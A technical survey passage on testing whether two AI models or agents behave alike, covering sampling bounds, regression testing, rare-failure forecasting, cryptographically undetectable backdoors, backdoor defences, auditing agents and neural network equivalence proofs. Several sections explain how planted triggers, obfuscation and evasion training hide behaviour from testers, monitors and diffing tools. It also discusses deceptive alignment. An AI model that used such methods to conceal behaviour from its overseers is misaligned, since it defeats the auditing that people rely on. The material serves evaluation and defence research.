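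For δ = ⅓, the number of samples needed is proportional to √N/ε². This bound was already known, and *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a short proof of it. When both distributions are unknown, as when a tester compares two black-box models, the number grows with the larger of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √N/ε².

The square root comes from the number of samples needed before an outcome repeats. A uniform distribution over N outcomes is at distance ½ from a uniform distribution over a randomly chosen half of them, but a tester who does not know which half was chosen learns nothing until some outcome occurs twice. The first repeats appear after roughly √N samples, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

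Language models choose their text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If 20 tokens are possible at each position, there are 20^L possible replies of length L. Ignoring constant factors, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 then leads to these numbers:

| Length of reply in tokens | Possible replies | Samples, √N/ε² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 450 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 180,000 |
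| 10 | 10^13 | 320 million |
| 20 | 10^26 | 10^15 |

Twenty tokens is about one sentence. These are worst cases, and a model that nearly always gives one of a few replies is much easier to test. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which applies kernel tests to commercial model services, relies on real text being concentrated in this way.

An engineer usually wants to accept a replacement that is nearly identical, but an identity test may reject it. A tolerant test, as defined in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021), must accept whenever the distance is at most ε₁ and reject whenever it is at least some larger ε₂. Tolerant testing can require far more samples. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) gives a procedure that distinguishes close distributions from distant ones using about √N/ε² + N/log N samples. For ten-token replies, the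 N/log N term is more than 300 billion, about a thousand times the √N/ε² term.

Agarwal and colleagues also allow strings of unlimited length. Their reference distributions give exponentially less probability to longer strings, so the tester can choose a maximum length beyond which strings have little total probability, and test only the finite set of strings up to that length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes this cutoff for checking a language model against a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that computes the probability of each string from numbers on its transitions.

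#### Testing one token at a time

Replay makes the number of queries manageable. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a tester who can submit any beginning of a reply and sample the next token. Estimating the distance between two models' replies within ε then takes about L²K/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the reply length in tokens and K is the largest number of possible next tokens. For 20-token replies with K = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 800,000 queries, compared with 10^15 samples without replay. Replay helps because both models can continue from the same beginning, so the tester doesn't have to wait for whole replies to coincide.

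Testing only whether two distributions are equal or far apart can take even fewer queries. *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (2024) gives a test for distributions over strings of L bits that needs about L/ε² queries of a similar kind.

Some services also return the probability of each possible next token. A tester can then draw a reply x from P, multiply the token probabilities to get P(x), do the same under Q to get Q(x), and use the identity

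d(P, Q) = average over x drawn from P of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)).

Every term in this average lies between 0 and 1. By a standard inequality for such averages, 150 replies give an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, whatever the length of the replies or the size of the vocabulary. Longer replies only increase the number of queries needed to compute each term. For replies of length L and an error of ε, the total is about L/ε² queries, which Price and colleagues prove is the best possible up to a constant factor.

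A service may return slightly different probabilities for identical requests. This noise alone can make two copies of one model appear to differ, so Price and colleagues average over repeated queries. But even a perfect estimate of the distance on one prompt doesn't establish the distance on another, which may be completely different.

### Test suites that leave nothing to chance

For some machines, a finite list of tests can rule out every fault. A deterministic finite-state machine has a fixed set of states, and in each state every input produces one output and leads to one next state. An implementation can give a wrong output or move to a wrong state, and a move to a wrong state may not show until several inputs later.

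The best-known method for finding both is the W-method. Let the specification have s states and assume that the implementation has at most m. The tester restarts the machine before each test and builds the tests from three pieces:

1. a sequence of inputs that leads to a chosen state of the specification, so that the tests together reach every state;
2. any sequence of up to m − s + 1 further inputs;
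3. a sequence from a set that can tell every two states of the specification apart, which checks where the machine has ended up.

The suite contains every combination of these pieces. An implementation that passes the whole suite is correct, provided that it has no more than m states. Hierons and Mousavi call such a suite m-complete.

The limit on states is unavoidable. An implementation can work correctly until it receives one particular sequence of ten inputs, like the code of a combination lock. It needs only about ten extra states to track how much of the code it has received. With 20 possible inputs there are about 10^13 codes, each of which gives a different faulty machine, so a complete suite has to try them all. Each further state the tester allows for multiplies the number of codes by 20.

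Agent B resembles this machine, with the cue as its code, and a language model has far too many states for a complete suite.

Standard test suites can miss faults when conformance allows a tolerance, because the tester may be unable to tell which state the machine is in. If the thermostat has a tolerance of half a degree, a reading of 19.4 could come from the state that should show 19.0 or the one that should show 19.8. Hierons and Mousavi suggest that a tolerance could also handle stochastic machines, by repeating each input sequence and checking whether the resulting distributions match within the tolerance. More repeats would allow a smaller tolerance, but their proof of completeness covers only deterministic machines.

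### Regression testing on a budget

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the price of one complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, the equivalence test with 68,000 runs per policy would cost between $0.7 million and $2 million. AgentAssay is a software framework that uses fewer runs to find regressions, which are drops in performance after an update.

The tester sets a threshold for the pass rate and computes a 95% confidence interval from the runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs is inconclusive, because the interval starts at about 79%. At the same 90% success rate, the result is still inconclusive after 100 runs but is a pass after 200.

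The rule for comparing two versions detects drops in pass rate less reliably than claimed. A new version passes if its pass rate is not significantly lower than the old one's and the test had enough power, say 90%, to detect a drop of size δ. It fails if the observed drop is both significant and at least δ. Bhardwaj states a theorem that a true drop of δ then leads to a fail at least 90% of the time. But when the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop is smaller than δ about half the time. With the number of runs that the theorem prescribes, the new version would fail in about 50% of tests, get an inconclusive verdict in 40% and pass in 10%. A pass is still some evidence against a large drop, since the power requirement rules out passing on very few runs. An equivalence test at the 5% level would halve the risk of passing a version whose true drop is δ.

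AgentAssay saves runs mainly by using Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if performance has dropped by their probability if it has not, and stops once this ratio is high or low enough to decide between the two. In experiments with four models on three kinds of task, this reduced the number of runs per check from 100 to 22 and the cost by 78%.

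The figure of 22 arises because every agent passed every run. If the test compares a pass rate of 100% with one of 90%, each pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the test stops when the ratio falls below 0.105, which takes 22 passes. By the bound for clean runs, 22 passes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 13%. They are enough to rule out a collapse in performance, but not failures that occur once in 1,000 runs.

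No agent's pass rate fell, so the experiments could not measure how well the pass/fail tests detect a regression, and Bhardwaj lists their detection power as zero. AgentAssay also computes a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers for each run, such as its length, its cost and how often the agent used each tool. Comparing fingerprints flagged a change in 86% of cases according to the paper's main table, but 79% according to its text. The experiments did not deliberately introduce regressions, so it is unclear how many of these flags were false alarms. Fingerprints record more detail than a pass or fail, so they can also reveal differences that do not matter to the specification.

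A further claim of 100% savings applies only to analysing recorded runs. Recorded runs can be used to check old behaviour against new rules, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression in a new version requires running that version.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A thousand test queries without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.003, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a failure may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

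The forecast concerns the worst query among n. Each elicitation probability p gets a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is close to a straight line. The score that only one query in n exceeds then satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. On this line, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by a constant. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−8) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−4), the forecast for the worst query is 10^(−2) among 10,000 and 10^(−1) among 100,000.

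They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full responses, and forecasts of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would be above ½ were correct 75% of the time.

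Such a forecast can fail for agent B. It extrapolates from test inputs that have some chance of eliciting the behaviour. If the test set lacks the cue, agent B's elicitation probabilities are all zero, so there is nothing to extrapolate from.

#### Later tests with repeated sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured elicitation probabilities for whole harmful responses. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, first taking the single response made up of the most likely token at each step, and then sampling 10,000 responses per request. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response for three of the models:

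| Model | Single response | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama and Qwen are indistinguishable by the single-response score and ten percentage points apart after 10,000 samples.

With plain sampling, it takes about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability 0.0001 at least once. Angell and colleagues reduce this number by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability. It matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough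 for probabilities of around 0.0001. The method requires white-box access, and a language model judges which responses are harmful.

They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The most harmful rewording of one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, raised the probability for the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the probability for another.

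A large sample of wordings worked better. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the remaining 70% was little more than twice the size of the sample and contained other wordings of the same requests.

### Where the future inputs come from

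The bounds from clean runs, the equivalence test and the forecasts all assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave to later work the cases where users start using a model in new ways or attackers adapt to it. Complete test suites avoid the assumption by trying every relevant input sequence, but they need a limit on the number of states.

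If the source of inputs changes by a known amount, the tests still give a partial guarantee. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. After 2,995 clean runs, the bound becomes 0.001 × c. Agent B's failure rate can equal this bound. If the cue appears in 1 test task out of 1,000 but in 1 user task out of 10, then c is 100 and the failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.1. If some inputs occur only in use, no finite c exists and the clean runs provide no bound.

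The draws must also be independent, and a large number of runs can hide the fact that they are not. A benchmark of 30 tasks, each run 100 times, gives 3,000 runs, about as many as the bound of 0.001 requires. But if the benchmark's author drew the 30 tasks at random, the chance that any of them contains agent B's cue is only 3%. The repeated runs would give a good estimate of how often an agent lapses at random on those 30 tasks, but almost no evidence about its behaviour on others.

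These bounds do not apply to an adversary who searches for inputs that make a policy fail, because the adversary isn't sampling from a fixed source. How well the policy holds up then depends on how much computation the search requires.

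## Complexity theory: testers with limited computing power

A tester who draws random tasks will probably meet agent B's cue within a few thousand runs, because 1 task in 1,000 contains it. Someone who wants to hide a difference between two policies can choose a far rarer cue. Whether a tester can still find the difference depends on how many inputs they can try and how much computing power they have.

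### Searching for one input among many

Suppose two policies behave identically except on a single trigger input, chosen uniformly at random from N possibilities. A black-box tester who makes q queries finds the trigger with probability at most q/N.

Basing each query on earlier replies doesn't help. Until the tester hits the trigger, the replies have the same distribution as the clean policy's, so the tester learns from each one only that one more input is not the trigger. With the other random draws fixed, the tester follows the same list of q inputs until a hit as it would on the clean policy. A randomly drawn trigger is on that list with probability at most q/N. The tester's verdict can differ between the policies only after a hit, so the distinguishing advantage is also at most q/N.

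For a trigger of 128 random bits, N is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A tester who makes 10^12 queries a second for a year makes about 3.2 × 10^19 queries, so the probability of finding the trigger is about 9 × 10^(−20). At the same speed, trying every possible 40-bit trigger takes about a second. The bound assumes that the trigger is random. If an attacker picks an English word, N is only the number of words a tester would have to try.

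The two policies can be at total variation distance 1 in the context that contains the trigger, so they are not equivalent over all contexts. For any particular trigger, some tester submits it on the first query, but the bound applies to a tester that does not know the outcome of the random draw.

### Indistinguishable to any efficient tester

Cryptographers often replace the requirement that no tester can tell two things apart with the requirement that no *efficient* tester can. Let P_n and Q_n be two distributions that depend on a security parameter n, such as the length of a secret key in bits. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every randomised tester A whose running time is at most a polynomial in n, the distinguishing advantage

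|Pr(A(Z) = 1 for Z drawn from P_n) − Pr(A(Z) = 1 for Z drawn from Q_n)|

is negligible. A function of n is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible and n^(−100) is not.

A negligible advantage multiplied by any polynomial number of repetitions is still negligible, so it doesn't need the separate limit on repetition that a fixed tolerance does. Equivalence is also preserved when the policies are placed inside an efficient context, because an efficient context inside another efficient context is still efficient.

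The definition also works for white-box testers. They can always tell two particular weight files apart by comparing them, so Z is a freshly drawn model, and the tester has to judge which of two training procedures produced it. However, the definition only describes what happens as n grows, so an engineer with a key of a given length still needs a calculation like the one for 128 bits.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can detect

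A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. With a backdoor, the company could sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

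They define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first is a dishonest training procedure that returns a model and a secret key, and the second uses the key to turn an input into a nearby one that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if the dishonestly trained models are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. *Black-box* undetectability covers testers who can only query the model, and *white-box* undetectability covers testers who also receive its full description, including the weights.

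#### The black-box theorem

The black-box theorem applies to any kind of model. If secure digital signatures exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The backdoored model differs from the clean one only on inputs that carry a valid signature.

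The proof shows by reduction that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also forge signatures. Suppose an efficient tester distinguishes the two models with advantage a. Both models give the same answers until the tester submits an input with a valid signature, so the tester must do this with probability at least a. A forger can run the tester, answer its queries with the clean model, and check each query with the public key. With probability at least a, one of the queries contains a valid signature, which the forger has obtained without the secret key. If forgery is infeasible, a must be negligible.

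A random password would also defeat a black-box search, but anyone who read the model's code or saw one input that triggers the backdoor could learn the password. If the backdoor uses signatures instead, a tester who reads the whole model may see that it contains a backdoor and still be unable to find an input that triggers it. Seeing earlier triggering inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

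The theorem is about classifiers, but the argument also applies to a stochastic policy that has the same action probabilities as the clean policy after every history without a valid signature. The two policies are equivalent up to a negligible tolerance for every efficient context without the secret key, but they can behave completely differently for a user who holds the key.

The result depends on the assumption that secure signatures exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle one of the best-known open problems in mathematics by showing that P differs from NP.

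#### The white-box theorem

The white-box theorem covers a narrower family of networks, called random Fourier features, which have one hidden layer with random weights and train only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such networks can contain a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. They assume that certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers.

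The honest and dishonest procedures differ only in the source of the random numbers. To prove the theorem, we train a model as usual with random numbers from an unknown source and give it to the tester. A tester who could recognise backdoored models could also recognise the source of the numbers, and could therefore be used to solve the lattice problems. So a bank that verified every step of the training on its own data would still be exposed to backdoors unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

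The white-box backdoor is weaker in other respects. Anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can trigger others. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an outsider can also efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs for these networks without the key, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. The theorem also relies on weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a pre-trained model's weights are fixed and have no such known distribution (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). Work from 2024 to 2026, including *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), extends the results to other kinds of model.

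### Deliberate backdoors and ordinary training

These theorems concern differences that an adversary plants by writing the mechanism into the model or tampering with its random numbers. They don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls only the training data, and the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the examples. A training procedure that installs the rule is therefore a method for learning it from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule. It also follows that poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

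Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Training is even less likely to produce a signature check when nobody has chosen the examples in order to hide something.

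However, Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggers, which a tester usually lacks. A fixed 128-bit password is easy to learn from examples, so poisoning can install it as a trigger. A black-box tester without an example is still limited by the q/N bound. A behaviour can therefore be practically impossible to find even when no cryptography is used to hide it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

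A defender can also alter the model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. The simplest option is to train a replacement, but this is expensive. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposes averaging a model's outputs over random changes to the input. This neutralises backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the added noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes. A little further training may not help either, because the same paper proves that any neural network can be rewritten, with the same outputs, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) does not change it.

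*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, based on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can draw a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. All three outputs are correct with probability at least 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without identifying the inputs on which the program is wrong.

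The same idea works for a machine-learning model if the correct answers have a suitable structure. For example, if they are close to a linear function of the input, the number of queries the defender needs to compute a safe answer does not grow with the number of input variables. Learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to the number of variables. The strictest version of the guarantee is itself a claim of equivalence, because it requires the distribution of repaired models to be within a negligible total variation distance of a distribution of clean models that the defender chose in advance.

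The structural assumption is about the task, so an attacker who controls only the model can't make it false. But the proofs cover functions such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees, and nobody has shown that a chatbot's correct replies have a comparable structure.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Recognising a trigger when it arrives can be easier than searching for it. A monitor on a deployed model has the actual input in hand and only needs to decide whether that input is suspicious. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

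1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, and on a random input it may differ with probability at most ε.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. The defender sees the function's full description.

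The random trigger is essential because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could swap the roles of the clean and backdoored functions, leaving the defender no way to tell which was which.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when

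ε = o(1/VC(F)),

which means that ε × VC(F) must tend to 0. Rarer differences are therefore *easier* to defend against.

The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. At least 80% of the time, this sample contains no input on which f and f* disagree, so the defender is in effect learning from f. The defender repeats the process, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in hand, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the proof gives a success probability of about 98.5%. For a class as rich as large neural networks, the same guarantee would need a far smaller ε, so Agent B's cue, at 1 in 1,000, would be much too common.

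This defence can take exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, and for sufficiently small ε, the results depend on the class:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any class with an efficient learning algorithm | Yes | The defender can relearn the function and vote |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in the time it takes to evaluate one tree | The trigger tends to end at an unusually deep leaf |
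| All circuits of polynomial size | No, under cryptographic assumptions | Obfuscation can hide the altered input |

In the last case, the defender can do barely better than chance, even if the two functions differ on only one input and the defender is given that input.

Christiano and colleagues hope to learn about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it sees signs of training and badly when it doesn't. They point out that the analogy is imperfect, because such a model's trigger need not be random, and relearning may reproduce the problem if it resembles the process that created it. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how the function computes its answer, like the one for decision trees. They also think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, although a trained network may be hard to read for other reasons.

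### How testers search in practice

The q/N bound assumes that every input except the trigger produces exactly the clean behaviour, but a real model's replies to other inputs often give the tester more information. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, for example, rewording a harmful request could make a harmful reply far more likely. A tester who can measure such changes can use them to guide the search for a failure. In an extreme case, if a model's reply probabilities shifted measurably with every correct bit of a 128-bit trigger, a tester could find the trigger with 129 queries, one for a starting guess and one to test each bit.

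#### Adaptive red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and it is adaptive when the tester uses earlier replies to choose the next attack. AI agents now do some of this work. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that receives a base model, a version fine-tuned with further training, and the training data. The agent investigates these with tools and returns a risk score from 0 to 10. It was tested on eight harmful fine-tunes and on five benign ones, which can reveal false alarms.

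In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent searches for a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. It succeeds only if its description captures the core of that behaviour, so "the model is biased" is too vague. The agent learns from one of the prompts that there is something to find, whereas a tester of a real model doesn't know whether there is.

Human experts can also fail at this kind of search. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams had to uncover a model's 52 hidden biases, and some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

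#### Automated comparison of two models

When a tester has both an old and a new model, software can look for systematic differences between their replies. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group prompts by topic and give the same prompts to both models. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a difference in plain words. Another language model then scores new replies against that description without being told which model wrote them. The difference counts as validated only if the scores separate the two models in a statistical test that corrects for the number of differences tried.

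To check the method, they instructed a copy of one of Google's Gemini models to adopt each of 36 personas and compared it with the original, four times per persona. For each persona, they used prompts about the other 35. The method recovered the persona from at least one topic in every run, and from 65% of topics on average. These were easy cases, because a persona affects replies on many subjects. On real changes, tested with prompts on 135 topics, the method validated more differences when the change was larger, with an average of 108 after extensive retraining on another model's reasoning and 41 after a narrower edit to a model's knowledge.

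This kind of comparison is poor at finding a rare trigger. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares models on 1,000 prompts from real users and groups the differences into recurring patterns. If 1 prompt in 1,000 contained agent B's cue, the sample would probably include it at most twice, too few times to form a recurring pattern.

A tester who can see a model's output scores can detect changes that don't show up in its replies. Diff Mining, a method by Kocher and colleagues, runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores rose most often. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. In models with planted biases, the method found more than a third of the biases without prompts aimed at them.

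An attacker can train a model to remove these traces. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on backdoored versions of a small language model. The best one, which compares the weights directly, ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well as any method on the unmodified backdoors, but it failed when training had penalised the model for departing from the base model on inputs without the trigger. Reordering the hidden units, which leaves the network's function unchanged, hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from Diff Mining, and no method withstood both kinds of evasion.

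## Formal proof that two models agree

Sampling and searching can both miss an input on which two models differ. A formal proof covers every input in a stated region, including those no tester would think to try, so it can rule out a rare trigger there. The proof requires exact mathematical definitions of the models, the region and "agree".

### When an algorithm can decide equality

A probabilistic automaton has finitely many hidden states, moves between them at random and produces an output at each step. Two automata are equivalent if they give every output sequence the same probability. There are infinitely many sequences, but Wen-Guey Tzeng published an algorithm in 1992 that decides whether two automata are equivalent in polynomial time. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) gives a short version based on linear algebra.

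Take three machines that output 0 or 1 at each step:

- Machine A has one state and outputs 0 or 1 with probability ½ each.
- Machine B has two states, H and T, and starts in either with probability ½. It outputs 1 in H and 0 in T, then moves to H or T with probability ½ each.
- Machine C is like B, but after an output in H it stays in H with probability 0.6.

We compare A with B using a triple (a | h, t) for each output sequence. The number a is the probability that A produces the sequence, h is the probability that B produces it and ends in H, and t is the probability that B produces it and ends in T. The machines agree on the sequence if a − h − t = 0. Before any output, the triple is (1 | ½, ½). After one output, whether 0 or 1, it is (½ | ¼, ¼), which is half the starting triple. Every further output halves it again, so a − h − t is always 0 and the machines agree on all sequences.

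With C in place of B, the list after the output 1 is (½ | 0.3, 0.2). The machines still agree on the probability of this output, but the list is not a multiple of the starting one, so the algorithm must continue from it. After a second 1, the list is (0.25 | 0.18, 0.12). Machine A therefore outputs "1, 1" with probability 0.25, and machine C does so with probability 0.30.

In general, the algorithm collects lists and adds a new one only if it is not a weighted sum of those already collected. Because each output changes the lists linearly, once no output produces a list that must be added, agreement on the collected lists implies agreement on every sequence. For machines with m and n states, at most m + n lists can be independent, so the search must stop. Kiefer also proves that if two machines differ, they differ on some sequence of at most m + n − 1 outputs. A and C have one and two states,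 so this bound is two, and they first differ after two outputs. The number of arithmetic operations grows as (m + n)³ times the number of possible outputs.

For machines that also take inputs, the algorithm treats each input–output pair as one symbol and decides whether two machines have the same transducer. It ignores hidden state, so it classifies A and B as equivalent although they are not bisimilar. Observations can also include information besides the output. *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) includes running time in a model of RSA encryption and shows that the encryption's vulnerability to timing attacks depends on whether the resulting automata are equivalent.

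No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Given any program M, we can build two agents. The first always asks before deleting a file. The second does the same, except that on the n-th request it first simulates n steps of M, and deletes without asking if M has halted by then. Both agents always respond, and they differ on some request exactly when M halts. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

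This does not prevent a proof for a particular pair of programs. A real computer also has finite memory, so it is in principle a finite automaton, but 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Three kinds of agreement between neural networks

Without sampling, a neural network computes a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study networks made of linear layers and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They compare a reference network f with a new network g over a region X of inputs:

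| Property | What must hold for every input in X |
| --- | --- |
| ε-equivalence | The outputs of f and g differ by less than ε |
| Top-1 equivalence | f and g give their highest score to the same class |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence | f and g choose the same class whenever f's confidence is at least δ |

Neither of the first two properties implies the other. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by 0.02 in each class but select different classes, whereas (1, 0) and (10, 0) select the same class but differ by 9 in the first class.

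An algorithm can decide both properties. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once these states are fixed, both networks are linear and the check is a routine optimisation problem. But 100 units have about 10^30 combinations of states. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. A method that is fast in every case is therefore very unlikely to exist. Practical tools instead compute approximate bounds and refine them where necessary.

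### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The obvious method is to bound the outputs of each network separately and subtract. This wastes information, because it allows for the two networks receiving different inputs. Differential verification passes a whole set of inputs through both networks together and bounds the difference between them at every layer:

1. At the input, both networks receive the same values, so the difference is 0.
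2. In a linear layer, f turns its values x into Wx + b, and g turns its values y into Vy + c. The new difference is W(x − y) + (W − V)y + (b − c). The old difference is thus multiplied by f's weights, and the mismatch between the two layers adds to it.
3. At a ReLU unit, the new difference lies between 0 and the old one.
4. At the output, the tool compares the bound with ε. If the bound is too large, the tool cuts the input region in half and tries each half separately.

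In the following example, each layer has one unit and the input lies between 0 and 1. The networks differ only in their first weight, which is 2 in f and 1.9 in g.

| Step | Range in f | Range in g | Difference from separate ranges | Tracked difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Multiply by 2 or 1.9 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.9 | −1.9 to 2 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Multiply by 3, subtract 2 | −2 to 4 | −2 to 3.7 | −5.7 to 6 | 0 to 0.3 |
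| ReLU | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3.7 | −3.7 to 4 | 0 to 0.3 |

The tracked difference proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.5, and the separate ranges do not.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, replaces these simple ranges with zonotopes, sets that record how each value depends on the inputs. Zonotopes handle linear layers exactly, even when each network is analysed separately. But a ReLU unit that is on for some inputs and off for others requires an approximation, and the errors from two separate approximations do not cancel. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that for two identical copies of a network, the tracked difference stays at exactly 0, while separate analysis accumulates error.

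### What VeryDiff proved

In the tests, g was usually a pruned version of f, made by removing some of f's units or weights and sometimes training the result further. The table compares VeryDiff with a version of itself that does not track differences, and with α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026.

| Task of the networks | Property | Queries | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved without tracking | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
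| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision warnings | ε-equivalence | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | ε-equivalence | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| Particle collisions at CERN | δ-Top-1 | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |

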